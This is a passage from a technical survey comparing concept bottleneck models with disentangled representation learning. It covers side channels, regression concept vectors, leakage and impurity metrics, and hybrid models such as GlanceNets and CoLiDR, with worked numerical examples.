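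Another remedy is a side channel, which passes information directly from the image to the label predictor. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes such bypasses as a pragmatic response to incomplete annotations, since a predictor restricted to an incomplete bottleneck can be much less accurate. With a side channel, the model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) stayed almost as accurate when up to 55% of its concepts were missing. In a test on pictures of clothing, the side channel was almost constant for trousers and dresses, which the concepts could fully identify, but varied a lot for shirts and T-shirts, where the concepts were not enough.

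The drawback is that a side channel can make corrections useless. If it also encodes wing colour, correcting "black wings" changes only one of the two places where the model stores that information. Marcou and colleagues address this by modelling the concepts and 20 unnamed variables as a joint normal distribution. When someone corrects a concept, the model also updates the unnamed variables that are correlated with it:

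change in unnamed variable = (covariance with the concept / variance of the concept) × change in concept

For example, a correction might raise the logit for "black wings" by 3.8. If the concept has a variance of 2 and its covariance with an unnamed variable is 0.6, that variable rises by (0.6 / 2) × 3.8 = 1.14. Training also penalises wrong label predictions made after all known concepts are set to their true values.

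Marcou and colleagues tested this model with only 22 of the 112 bird concepts and 9 of the 85 concepts in AwA2. It predicted the labels better than competing bottleneck models, and corrections still worked. But the 20 extra variables have no names, so a person correcting the model cannot check what they contribute.

### When concepts are quantities

TCAV needs examples that have a concept and examples that lack it, which is awkward for something like the size of a cell nucleus. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore replaced its classifier with a regression. They applied the method to a network that decides whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour:

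1. Measure the concept, such as the average area of the nuclei, in 300 patches of breast tissue.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts this measurement from the activations at one layer. Its weights form the regression concept vector, which points towards larger nuclei.
3. For each test patch, compute how fast the tumour score changes as the activations move along this vector.

TCAV would report only how often the score rises. Graziani and colleagues instead compute

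Br = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

where R² is the share of the variation in the concept that the regression explains. Suppose two concepts both have a mean sensitivity of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, but R² is 0.8 for one and 0.1 for the other. If the sensitivities are normally distributed, TCAV gives both concepts a score of about 0.98. Br is 1.6 for the first and 0.2 for the second, because the network barely encodes the second concept. A final step divides all the scores by the largest absolute value, so that they lie between −1 and 1.

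In the tumour network, higher contrast within the nuclei made a tumour diagnosis more likely, with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. A texture measure of how closely neighbouring pixels resemble each other had the opposite effect, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. The Euler coefficient, which describes holes in a shape, had an unstable R² and a Br near zero. Its p-value was nevertheless 0.01 with TCAV, compared with 1.0 with Br.

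R² is a sensible check if it is computed on patches that were not used to fit the regression. A layer of this network has many thousands of activations, so a regression on 300 patches could fit even random numbers perfectly. The tumour network is a classifier, but the same derivative would also work for a network that predicts a quantity.

### Rounding, corrections and units

A model can also turn a quantity into a yes-or-no concept, but this loses information. Suppose an arthritis grade always equals the degree of joint narrowing, and the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally common. If the concept records only whether narrowing is at least 2, the best predictions of the grade are 0.5 and 2.5. Even if the model predicts the concept perfectly, its root mean square error is 0.5, worse than that of any model in Koh and colleagues' x-ray comparison.

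*AnyBottle* (2026) compared continuous and binary concept values in a method that selects which concepts a bottleneck needs. With continuous values, the method needed fewer concepts on every dataset and was at least as accurate on most of them. Binary values can still be useful when a person or a logical rule needs a clear "present" or "absent".

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that bottleneck models extend easily to continuous concepts and regression targets. Training then usually minimises squared error instead of cross-entropy. Correcting continuous concepts takes more thought. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that the percentile method for correcting logits assumes binary concepts. It would not work for a continuous concept such as the size of a nucleus. Koh and colleagues'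 x-ray model instead accepts the correct value directly, although a person first has to convert it to the model's units.

Units also affect training. If one concept is an angle in degrees and another is a grade from 0 to 3, an error of 10 degrees adds 100 to the squared loss, while an error of one grade adds 1. Training will therefore mostly reduce the error in the angle. Koh and colleagues prevented this by rescaling every x-ray concept to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

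As a result, their concept errors and task errors are in different units. The bottleneck's typical concept error of 0.53 is in standard deviations, so it leaves about 0.53² = 28% of the variation unexplained. The task error of 0.418 is in grades, so the share of variation explained depends on how much the grades vary. If all four grades were equally common, the model would explain 86% of their variation. If 85% of the knees had grade 0 and 5% had each of the others, a model with the same error would explain 71%.

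Regression can also require a more flexible label predictor. For example, no single linear formula can represent distance in terms of the concepts speed and time, because distance is their product. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) use several formulas and a selector that chooses between them for each input. With M linear formulas and n concepts, their bound on the largest error shrinks in proportion to 1/M^(2/n). Halving the bound takes twice as many formulas for two concepts, but 32 times as many for ten. Another version of the method searches for formulas made from operations the user understands, such as multiplication or square roots.

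De Santis and colleagues tested these models on classification and regression and found that several formulas can compensate for missing concepts. This may be partly because the selector receives the original input. A choice among four formulas can convey up to two bits of information that the concepts do not contain.

### Does disentanglement reduce the number of labels a task needs?

In their study of 12,000 unsupervised models, Locatello and colleagues found that more disentangled codes were not reliably more label-efficient. They were testing a common argument for disentanglement, that a predictor should need fewer labels if each factor already has its own coordinate. They trained classifiers to recover the true factors from the codes and measured efficiency as the accuracy with 100 labels divided by the accuracy with 10,000.

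Higher disentanglement scores correlated with higher accuracy on dSprites, but the correlation was weak or absent on some other datasets. Locatello and colleagues also warn that few of their models were well disentangled, so better-disentangled models might give a different result. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* therefore concludes only that more disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce the number of labels needed.

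Their efficiency score can also be misleading. A code whose accuracy rises from 45% to 90% scores 0.5, while one that rises from 30% to 40% scores 0.75 despite being less accurate at both training-set sizes. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio. On Shapes3D, its method kept 89.0% of its accuracy when given 100 labels instead of 10,000, compared with 86.3% for another disentanglement method, DyGA. Since every method in the comparison aims for disentanglement, the result provides little evidence about whether disentanglement itself helps.

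The benefits were clearer in a harder task. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) created puzzles with a three-by-three grid of images, with the last image missing. In each row, one or more factors stayed the same, such as the colour of the objects. A network had to choose the missing image from six options, using codes from one of 360 unsupervised VAEs.

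Early in training, networks with more disentangled codes were more accurate, and disentanglement predicted accuracy much better than reconstruction error did. After 100,000 training steps, the relationship between disentanglement and accuracy had largely disappeared, and reconstruction error was the better predictor. With enough examples, a network can apparently learn to use an entangled code if the code contains the necessary information.

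Van Steenkiste and colleagues use "few samples" to mean the first 20,000 training steps, even though each step used 32 new puzzles, for a total of up to 640,000. Locatello and colleagues repeated the experiment on Shapes3D with their weakly supervised Ada-GVAE and again found a benefit only early in training.

### Why the predictor matters

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for these mixed results in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*. They prove that if one code is an invertible linear mixture of another, an ordinary linear predictor fitted by maximum likelihood makes the same predictions from both. Disentanglement helps only if the task depends on few factors and the predictor favours using few coordinates.

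Suppose the target is three times the heart's horizontal position, z₁. In the code rotated by 45 degrees, z₁ = (u₁ − u₂) / √2, so two predictors are equally good:

y = 3z₁, or y = 2.12u₁ − 2.12u₂

A predictor limited to one coordinate can still predict the target perfectly from the disentangled code, but it can explain only half of the target's variation from the rotated code. This limit is useful when labels are scarce, because a predictor that uses fewer coordinates is less likely to fit noise.

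Lachapelle and colleagues tested this with two kinds of linear regression. Lasso sets unhelpful weights to exactly zero, while ridge regression shrinks all the weights. With very few examples and a target that depended on 5% of the factors, lasso on the disentangled code gave the best predictions. With many examples, all combinations of regression and code did about equally well.

They also prove the other direction, that a representation must become disentangled if many tasks share it and each task's predictor uses as few coordinates as possible. The result requires that, for every factor, the tasks that do not need it together cover all the other factors. For example, with position, scale and orientation, tasks that depend on each of the three possible pairs are enough. The theorem assumes infinitely many sufficiently varied tasks, but the factors may be correlated and need no labels.

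In a test on Shapes3D, each regression target was a weighted sum of a few factors plus noise. The lasso version recovered the factors well even when they were strongly correlated, while ICA did much worse in that case. This approach suits someone who has labels for many related tasks but no concept annotations, although the factors it finds are unlabeled.

In another regression test, *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) used linear probes to measure how easily geometric information could be recovered from networks that predict the properties of molecules and materials. With 50 labelled examples, the probe on a network called PaiNN had an R² of 0.296, higher than the 0.262 that the probe on SchNet reached with 2,000. The organisation of a representation can therefore matter as much as the number of labels, though PaiNN may also contain more geometric information. These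 networks are not generative models, and "disentangled" here means that a linear probe can separate the information.

There seems to be no direct comparison of the two traditions on a regression task. Kazhdan and colleagues compared them only on classification, De Santis and colleagues tested only concept models, and Lachapelle and colleagues tested only disentangled codes. A fair comparison would use the same images and the same number of concept labels, and would include a target that depends on an unnamed concept. For example, models could predict the sum of a heart's horizontal position and scale in dSprites when only position is a named concept. Scale has a standard deviation of 0.17 in that dataset, so a strict bottleneck could not get its root mean square error below 0.17, however many labels it had. A VAE could do better, but only if its code included scale, which it might omit because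 scale changes so few pixels.

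## How pure are the learned concepts, and how can that be measured?

A bottleneck model can predict every concept correctly and still pass other information to its label predictor. In one test by Almudévar and colleagues, the concepts were the colour and size of the object in Shapes3D images, and the task was to recognise its shape. Colour and size barely help in guessing the shape, yet a jointly trained bottleneck model got both the concepts and the shape right for every image. Two variants that restrict what reaches the label predictor recognised only 29.7% of the shapes, where guessing would give 25%. The joint model's values for colour and size must therefore also have contained information about the shape.

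Researchers call such extra information leakage or impurity, often without distinguishing the two. Here, leakage means information in a learned concept that helps predict the task but does not belong to that concept. Impurity means information about other concepts, beyond what the true concepts carry about one another. For example, if black wings usually occur with a black tail, the true label for "black wings" already helps predict the tail's colour. The learned value is impure only if it predicts the tail's colour better than the true label does.

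### Where the extra information comes from

Joint training rewards leakage, as in the example of the unannotated eye ring. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used models with a single concept to grade knee x-rays. The joint models' typical error was 0.44 to 0.50 of a grade, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 using the concept's true value.

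Training the concepts before the label removes this incentive, but not all of the leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues' sequential models also beat the true concept value for nine of the ten concepts, though by no more than 0.09. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) constructed a clearer case with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the task was to say whether a digit was odd or even. They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and a predictor using those true values could only guess. A network that received the two predicted probabilities was still right 69% of the time.

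This happens because a predicted probability depends on how close an image is to the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might get a probability of 0.03 while the 0 gets 0.0001. Both images are classified as "not 4", but the difference between their probabilities helps identify the digit.

A missing concept makes the problem worse. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the label was "yes" if at least two were present. They scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The true values of two of the concepts predict the label with an AUC of 0.875, but a joint model with only those two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two neurons predicted the missing concept with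 an AUC of about 0.75.

Adding a spare neuron did not help, because it did not reliably learn the missing concept. Even with all three concepts labelled, each neuron predicted the other two concepts with an AUC above 0.6.

Concept whitening, which removes correlations between activations, did not prevent leakage either. Two values can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, a number drawn evenly from −1 to 1 is uncorrelated with its own square. In a whitened network trained on digits, Mahinpei and colleagues could predict any of three concepts from any of the concept axes.

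### Two measures from disentanglement research

Disentanglement researchers already had scores for how well a code separates its factors. Two common ones are DCI disentanglement, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, and the mutual information gap from Chen and colleagues' work on β-TCVAE.

To compute DCI disentanglement, a researcher trains a predictor for each factor on all the coordinates and records how much it relies on each one. Suppose a code has three coordinates and the factors are position and scale:

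| Coordinate | Importance for position | Importance for scale | Share of its importance | Disentanglement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% and 10% | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0% and 100% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.1 |

If pᵢⱼ is the share of coordinate i's importance that goes to factor j, and K is the number of factors, the coordinate's disentanglement is

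Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_K pᵢⱼ

A coordinate's score is 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is the average of these scores, weighted in proportion to each coordinate's total importance, which gives 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.67.

The mutual information gap starts from the factors instead. For each one,

gap = (information in the best coordinate − information in the runner-up) / entropy of the factor

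The six equally common scales in dSprites have an entropy of 2.58 bits. If the best coordinate contains 2.0 bits of information about scale and the second-best contains 0.4, the gap is 1.6 / 2.58 = 0.62. The final score is the average over all factors.

These measures work poorly for annotated concepts because real concepts are often correlated. Suppose half of all birds have black wings, half have a black tail, and the two labels agree for 90% of birds. Each label gives 0.53 bits of information about the other, out of a possible 1 bit. Even a representation that copies the labels exactly would have a gap of only 1 − 0.53 = 0.47.

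The measures also usually assume one number per concept, but concept whitening can represent a concept as a map of activations, and concept embedding models, a newer kind of bottleneck model, use a vector for each concept.

### The oracle and niche impurity scores

In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) propose two scores that avoid these assumptions. Their oracle impurity score compares the learned concepts with the true ones:

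1. For every pair of concepts i and j, train a small network to predict the true value of j from the learned representation of i, and record its AUC.
2. Do the same using the true value of i instead of the learned representation.
3. Subtract the second set of AUCs from the first, and combine the differences into one score.

With k concepts, the score is

OIS = (2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences)

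Suppose the concepts are "heart" and "large", and they are independent:

| Prediction | AUC from the true value | AUC from the learned value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heart" from "heart" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Large" from "heart" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| "Heart" from "large" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| "Large" from "large" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The score is (2/2) × √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If the true labels had also predicted each other with AUCs of 0.8 and 0.9, the score would have been zero. This comparison with the true labels makes the score usable with correlated concepts. The small networks can also take vectors as input.

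The oracle score examines one learned concept at a time, so it can miss information spread over several. Suppose a model stores a random bit alongside "heart" for each image. Alongside "left half", it stores the same bit if the heart is small and the opposite bit if it is large. Neither bit alone predicts the size, but comparing them reveals it.

The niche impurity score is meant to detect such cases. For each true concept, it leaves out the learned concepts whose correlation with that concept exceeds a threshold, then measures how well a classifier can predict the true concept from the rest. The score is the classifier's AUC, averaged over all true concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A value near 0.5 means the remaining learned concepts contain no useful information about the true concepts. Unlike the oracle score, it does not subtract how well the true concepts predict one another,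 so correlations between them can raise it even if the representation is pure.

### A test with hidden concepts

To check whether the scores detect impurity, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built two representations of five weakly correlated yes-or-no concepts. In the pure version, each concept gets a random value between 0.95 and 1 if it is present and between 0 and 0.05 if it is absent.

The impure version uses the same two ranges but divides each into 16 intervals, one for every combination of the other four concepts. For example, if the concept is present and the other four are absent, present, absent, present, its value lies between 0.9656 and 0.9688. If the other four are absent, present, present, absent, it lies in the next interval, between 0.9688 and 0.9719. Both values look like a confident "present", but someone who knows the code can recover all five concepts from either one.

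| Measure | Pure version | Impure version |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity (lower is better) | 4.69% | 22.58% |
| Niche impurity (lower is better) | 66.25% | 72.36% |
| Mutual information gap (higher is better) | 99.93% | 99.93% |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99% | 99.50% |

The impurity scores rose clearly, while the disentanglement measures hardly changed. This shows that a nearly perfect disentanglement score does not rule out hidden information. But the mutual information gap failed because of how Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated it, not because of its definition. Every coordinate in the impure version determines every concept, so the exact gap would be 0. For their estimate, they sorted the values into 20 bins, each about 0.05 wide, so all 16 intervals for "present" fell into a single bin. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is sensitive to such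 choices.

DCI probably missed the hidden information for a different reason. A predictor that can use all five coordinates doesn't need the hidden copies, because the concept's own coordinate is much easier to use.

The oracle score also missed much of the impurity. If the small networks had decoded the intervals perfectly, the score would have been about 75%, not 23%. A low score may therefore mean only that the networks failed to find the information.

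### Comparing the two traditions

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then applied both scores to methods from each tradition. They turned the factors of dSprites and Shapes3D into yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a shape is in the left half of the image. For methods that learn without concept labels, they matched each concept to the coordinate that predicted it best, using each coordinate only once. They trained every model with five random seeds, on independent and on correlated concepts.

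Concept bottleneck models were the purest by both scores, but concept labels did not guarantee purity. Concept whitening had the same kind of labels, yet by the oracle score it was at least as impure as the unsupervised methods. Two methods that learned concepts from task labels alone, including Yeh and colleagues' search for a sufficient set of concepts, were more impure than some of the VAEs.

The ranking of the VAEs depended on the score. Individual coordinates were purer in the unsupervised models (an ordinary VAE and β-VAE) than in Ada-GVAE and Ada-ML-VAE, which trained on pairs of images, but the order was reversed on the niche score.

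The weakly supervised codes predicted the concepts less well even when a classifier used all their coordinates. When the whole code contains less information about the concepts, the niche score has less to detect, so the reversal does not necessarily mean that pairs improved the separation of concepts.

The oracle score has the opposite problem, because it also increases when a coordinate lacks information about its own concept. If every coordinate were random noise, the score for k independent concepts would be 1/√k, or 0.45 for five concepts. That is twice the score of the constructed code that contained all the other concepts. A VAE's high score may mean that its coordinates do not match the concepts, rather than that they contain information about other concepts. Scores are also hard to compare between datasets, because pure noise would score only 0.09 with 112 independent concepts.

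Classifiers trained on each method's whole representation predicted the task about equally well, so comparing task accuracy would not have revealed any of these differences. A person who relies on individual concepts could still notice them.

### When impurity makes corrections fail

Impurity matters most in practice when someone corrects a concept by hand. Suppose a joint model gives "heart" a logit of 3 for small hearts and 5 for large ones, and its label predictor uses this difference to infer size. A user who confirms that a small shape is a heart replaces the 3 with the 95th percentile of the "heart" logits, say 5.3. The label predictor then treats the small heart as a large one, even though the user was right that the shape is a heart.

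Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues observed this kind of failure on dSprites. They trained two bottleneck models with similar concept and task accuracy, one using probabilities and the other using logits. When they replaced randomly chosen concepts with their true values, task accuracy rose in the probability model but fell considerably in the logit model. The logit model had higher impurity by both scores.

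The two models also differed in how they received corrections, so the researchers compared two logit models with label predictors of different sizes. Corrections helped the model with the larger predictor but harmed the other, which was again more impure. The correction method is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but four models are too few to show how reliably the scores predict failure.

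Parisini and colleagues (2025) give a more extreme example in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. They trained two bottleneck models on Shapes3D with different weights on the concept loss, and both models predicted the concepts and the task with 100% accuracy. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with their true values, the model with the higher weight did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts. The other model's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower.

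Impurity can also come from a misleading background. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on a version of dSprites in which 75% of the training images had a grey background whose shade matched their class. The model still predicted the concepts well on ordinary images, but performed poorly on the task. Both impurity scores were higher than for a model trained without the shades. The background was not an annotated concept, but it indicated the class and therefore carried information about several concepts at once.

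### Predicting a concept from the wrong part of the image

A concept value can be accurate and pure even if the model inferred it from the wrong part of the image. For example, a model might recognise a crow by its head and therefore predict that its tail is black. If the resulting value matches the true label, it contains no more information about other concepts than the label does, so neither impurity score will detect the problem.

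Margeloiu and colleagues looked for such cases with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a concept's predicted value. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. This happened in both independently and jointly trained models. The researchers note, however, that saliency methods may not be suited to bottleneck models.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested the models more directly by changing the images. They used photographs of birds, everyday scenes from a dataset called COCO, and drawings in which each position contained a square or a triangle. In one test they covered either the region that shows a concept or a region that belongs to an unrelated concept. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability:

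| Images | Concept's own region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

In the drawings, the model relied mainly on the correct region. For the birds, it made almost no difference which part the researchers covered. In one case, covering the tail did not change the predicted tail colour.

The bird labels may encourage this, because after Koh and colleagues' majority vote they describe the species rather than the individual bird.

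In another test, Raman and colleagues searched for the pixel changes outside a concept's region that most changed the model's prediction for that concept. In the drawings, the shapes at different positions were independent, so there was no shortcut to learn. All the models were perfectly accurate, but these changes shifted the predictions by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. This shows that the models are easy to manipulate, but it is weaker evidence about which parts of an image they normally use. Covering an unrelated shape changed the predictions of the same kind of model by only 0.052.

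The oracle and niche scores did not distinguish models that were more vulnerable to these changes from less vulnerable ones. Raman and colleagues see dependence on the wrong region as a separate problem from leakage, and adding a direct connection from the image to the label predictor did not reduce that dependence.

### Competing definitions of leakage

Parisini and colleagues object to the impurity scores on other grounds. They argue that bottleneck models that pass on only zeros and ones should have no leakage. Yet the oracle score for such models was above zero on every dataset they tried, and sometimes as high as for models with substantial leakage. The score also varied a lot when they recalculated it for the same model, because each calculation trains new networks.

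They propose two scores based on mutual information, written I, and entropy, written H. Let cᵢ be the true value of a concept, ĉᵢ the learned value and y the label. The concepts-task leakage score is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)), averaged over the concepts

If a learned value contains 0.6 bits of information about a label with an entropy of 2 bits, and the true value contains 0.2 bits, the concept's score is (0.6 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.2. A second score, interconcept leakage (ICL), measures how much more information two learned concepts contain about each other than the true ones do.

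Parisini and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted the loss of accuracy when every concept is replaced with its true value. Across eight datasets, the correlations were 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL and −0.06 to 0.82 for the oracle score. CTL did better than the oracle score on all eight datasets, while ICL, which is closer to what the oracle score measures, did better on only five.

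The oracle score did well in a different test. Almudévar and colleagues left some properties out of the annotations and measured how much information about them remained in several kinds of model. The rank correlation between this amount and the oracle score was between 0.66 and 0.90, and was stronger than the correlation with DCI on four of the five datasets.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as what the learned concepts reveal about the label once all the true concepts are known:

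leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Researchers estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and learned concepts together. If the average log loss is 0.60 with the first and 0.25 with the second, the estimated leakage is 0.35. In tests on artificial data, the estimates generally followed the amount of leakage the researchers had built in, although a few were negative, which is impossible for true leakage.

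These definitions can disagree about the same model. Suppose the learned value for "black wings" also contains some other property:

| Other property | Oracle score | CTL | Makonnen and colleagues' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill shape, an annotated concept that helps identify the species | Rises | Rises | Stays at zero |
| Eye ring, not annotated but needed to identify the species | Rises only if the ring predicts an annotated concept | Rises | Rises |
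| Camera angle, not annotated and irrelevant to the species | Stays at zero | Stays at zero | Stays at zero |

The case in the last row occurred in Almudévar and colleagues' version of Shapes3D, where a bottleneck model's concept values reduced the uncertainty about orientation by 20.6%, although orientation was neither annotated nor relevant to the task. Galliamov and colleagues define leakage broadly enough to include such information, and both groups train models to remove it.

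Rounding concept values to zero or one does not always prevent leakage, contrary to Parisini and colleagues' argument. Suppose two species are equally common, and 90% of one species but only 10% of the other have a red belly. If the belly is hidden, a model that recognises the species will predict "red" for every bird of the first species and "not red" for every bird of the second. Its rounded predictions then determine the species, while the true belly labels provide only 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to identify it. CTL would be 0.47, even if the model had never trained on species labels.

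A low score does not show that the concepts explain the prediction, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL and ICL for four architectures, each trained with one seed. ECBM scored close to zero on both, while the other three had a CTL of 0.05 to 0.11. ECBM scored low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

A model with leakage does not always respond badly to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped develop the oracle score, argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that some leakage is benign. On this view, extra information does no harm as long as corrections change only the part of the representation that belongs to the concept being corrected.

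One of the paper's bird models had 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled activations, and was trained with a penalty for wrong predictions made after all the concepts had been corrected. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck model, and predicted the concepts about as well. It also responded better to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five activations with the largest weights for a species were the same in both models. This suggests that the models used the concepts in similar ways, but it doesn't show how much the more accurate model's predictions depended on the unlabelled activations.

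## Can one model combine concept labels with disentanglement?

Several researchers have built models that use both concept labels and disentanglement, because labels name a model's values without keeping other information out of them, and disentanglement separates factors without naming them. Some add concept labels to a VAE. Others keep a classifier and take from disentanglement only the idea that each value should carry one kind of information.

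### GlanceNets: labels for part of a VAE's code

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) divides a VAE's latent code into two parts. The first has coordinates for the named concepts, and a single linear layer predicts the label from these alone, as in a bottleneck model. The decoder uses both parts to reconstruct the image. If shape and scale are the named concepts, the heart's position can go in the second part.

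Let z_C be the named coordinates. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z) + log p(y | z_C)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | y)) − γ L_C

where the average is over codes that the encoder draws for the image. The four terms work as follows:

- The first rewards accurate reconstruction, so the whole code has to describe the image and not only its label.
- The second rewards predicting the correct label from the named coordinates.
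- The third is the usual VAE penalty, except that each class has its own prior. The codes of one class gather around a central point, called its prototype.
- The fourth pulls each named coordinate towards its annotated value, using the same kind of loss as the few-labels study. It needs labels for only some of the images.

The aim is to align the named coordinates with factors that people understand. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues put their two requirements for alignment into one formula for a coordinate m:

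m = μ(g, noise)

where g is a single factor, the noise is independent, and μ on average only rises or only falls. For example, a coordinate equal to 2 × scale − 1, plus a small random error, is aligned with scale. A coordinate equal to 0.9 × scale + 0.1 × position is not, because it changes when the heart moves. Two coordinates may follow the same factor, since a person can trace both back to it.

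Marconato and colleagues measure alignment using DCI disentanglement with a linear predictor. This can underrate a coordinate that always increases with its factor, but not linearly.

Experiments on dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models, using concept labels for 1% to 100% of the training images. GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of 15 comparisons, and about as accurate on the task in 14. The difference in alignment reached 15% on dSprites and was at least 8% on MPI3D. On CelebA it was almost 8% with full labels, but with labels for 1% of the images both models did badly.

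These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers computed the task labels from the factors themselves, so no relevant concept was missing. For CelebA, they kept only ten attributes that bottleneck models could already learn well. Even 1% of the dSprites training set is about 5,900 images, far more than the 100 that the few-labels study used.

### Rejecting unfamiliar images

A GlanceNet also rejects images unlike its training images instead of classifying them. It does so if an image's code is too far from every class prototype or if the decoder reconstructs the image too poorly. Marconato and colleagues set the thresholds so that 95% of the training images pass.

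They tested this on a problem from Mahinpei and colleagues, in which a model's values for "is a 4" and "is a 5" help predict whether other digits are odd or even. They trained the models only on 4s and 5s. A GlanceNet might reject a 3 because its code is far from both prototypes, and an 8 because the decoder cannot reconstruct it. In a second test, they trained the models on dSprites images with every shape near the centre, and the task was to predict whether a shape was close to one corner.

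The leakage score is 2 × |accuracy − ½|, so a score of 28% means the model was right 64% of the time. The researchers gave a random label to each image that a GlanceNet rejected.

| Test | Bottleneck model | GlanceNet without rejection | GlanceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits | 28% | 30% | 2% |
| Position in dSprites | 80% | 98% | Negligible |

Without the rejection step (middle column), the partly disentangled model leaked at least as much as the ordinary bottleneck. The full GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the digits. If the other 15% had leaked at the same 30% rate, the overall score would have been 0.15 × 30% = 4.5%, so rejection accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

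Refusing to classify an unfamiliar image is sensible, but it doesn't help with familiar ones. The unannotated eye ring appears in the training photographs, so a GlanceNet would not reject a bird for having one. The second term of its objective also rewards encoding the ring's colour in "black wings", just as a joint bottleneck model's objective does. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that a perfectly aligned model has no such leakage, because each named coordinate depends only on its own factor. The two tests above give little evidence of how close a GlanceNet comes to this on ordinary images.

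### CoLiDR: several coordinates for one concept

GlanceNets assume that each named concept is one of the factors that generated the data. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) argue in *CoLiDR* that this rarely holds outside synthetic datasets. CelebA's annotations include "black hair", "blond hair", "wavy hair" and "straight hair". If each were a separate factor, the model would have no single variable for hair colour, and it could not reuse the colour in "black hair" to describe a black beard. A concept such as "attractive" depends on even more variables, and on the annotator's taste.

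CoLiDR therefore lets a concept combine several coordinates. A β-VAE first produces a code z. Each coordinate then passes through its own small network aⱼ, and each concept is a weighted sum of the results:

cᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ(zⱼ)

Suppose the transformed coordinates for one face are 0.9 for darkness, 0.8 for hair on the head and 0.1 for beard. "Black hair" might give darkness and hair a weight of 5 each and add a constant of −7. Its score is then 4.5 + 4 − 7 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. "Black beard" could also use the darkness coordinate, giving darkness and beard a weight of 5 each and adding the same constant. Its score is then 4.5 + 0.5 − 7 = −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12.

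This structure covers many combined concepts, but not all. It can represent a rectangle's area from its width and height, because the logarithm of the area is the sum of their logarithms. But it cannot represent "the beard is the same colour as the hair", because a dark beard counts in favour of that concept only if the hair is dark too.

A second set of networks reconstructs the code from the concepts, and training penalises the difference between the original and reconstructed codes. The model also has extra unannotated concepts, which can hold information that the annotated ones leave out. Only the annotated concepts reach the linear label predictor. A further penalty favours using few coordinates.

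Sinha and colleagues compared the accuracy of three models on the task label, with GlanceNet running without its rejection step:

| Model | dSprites | Shapes3D | CelebA | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model | 92.4% | 91.3% | 82.8% | 53.1% |
| GlanceNet | 93.1% | 91.5% | 81.4% | 51.7% |
| CoLiDR | 92.9% | 91.6% | 82.8% | 52.1% |

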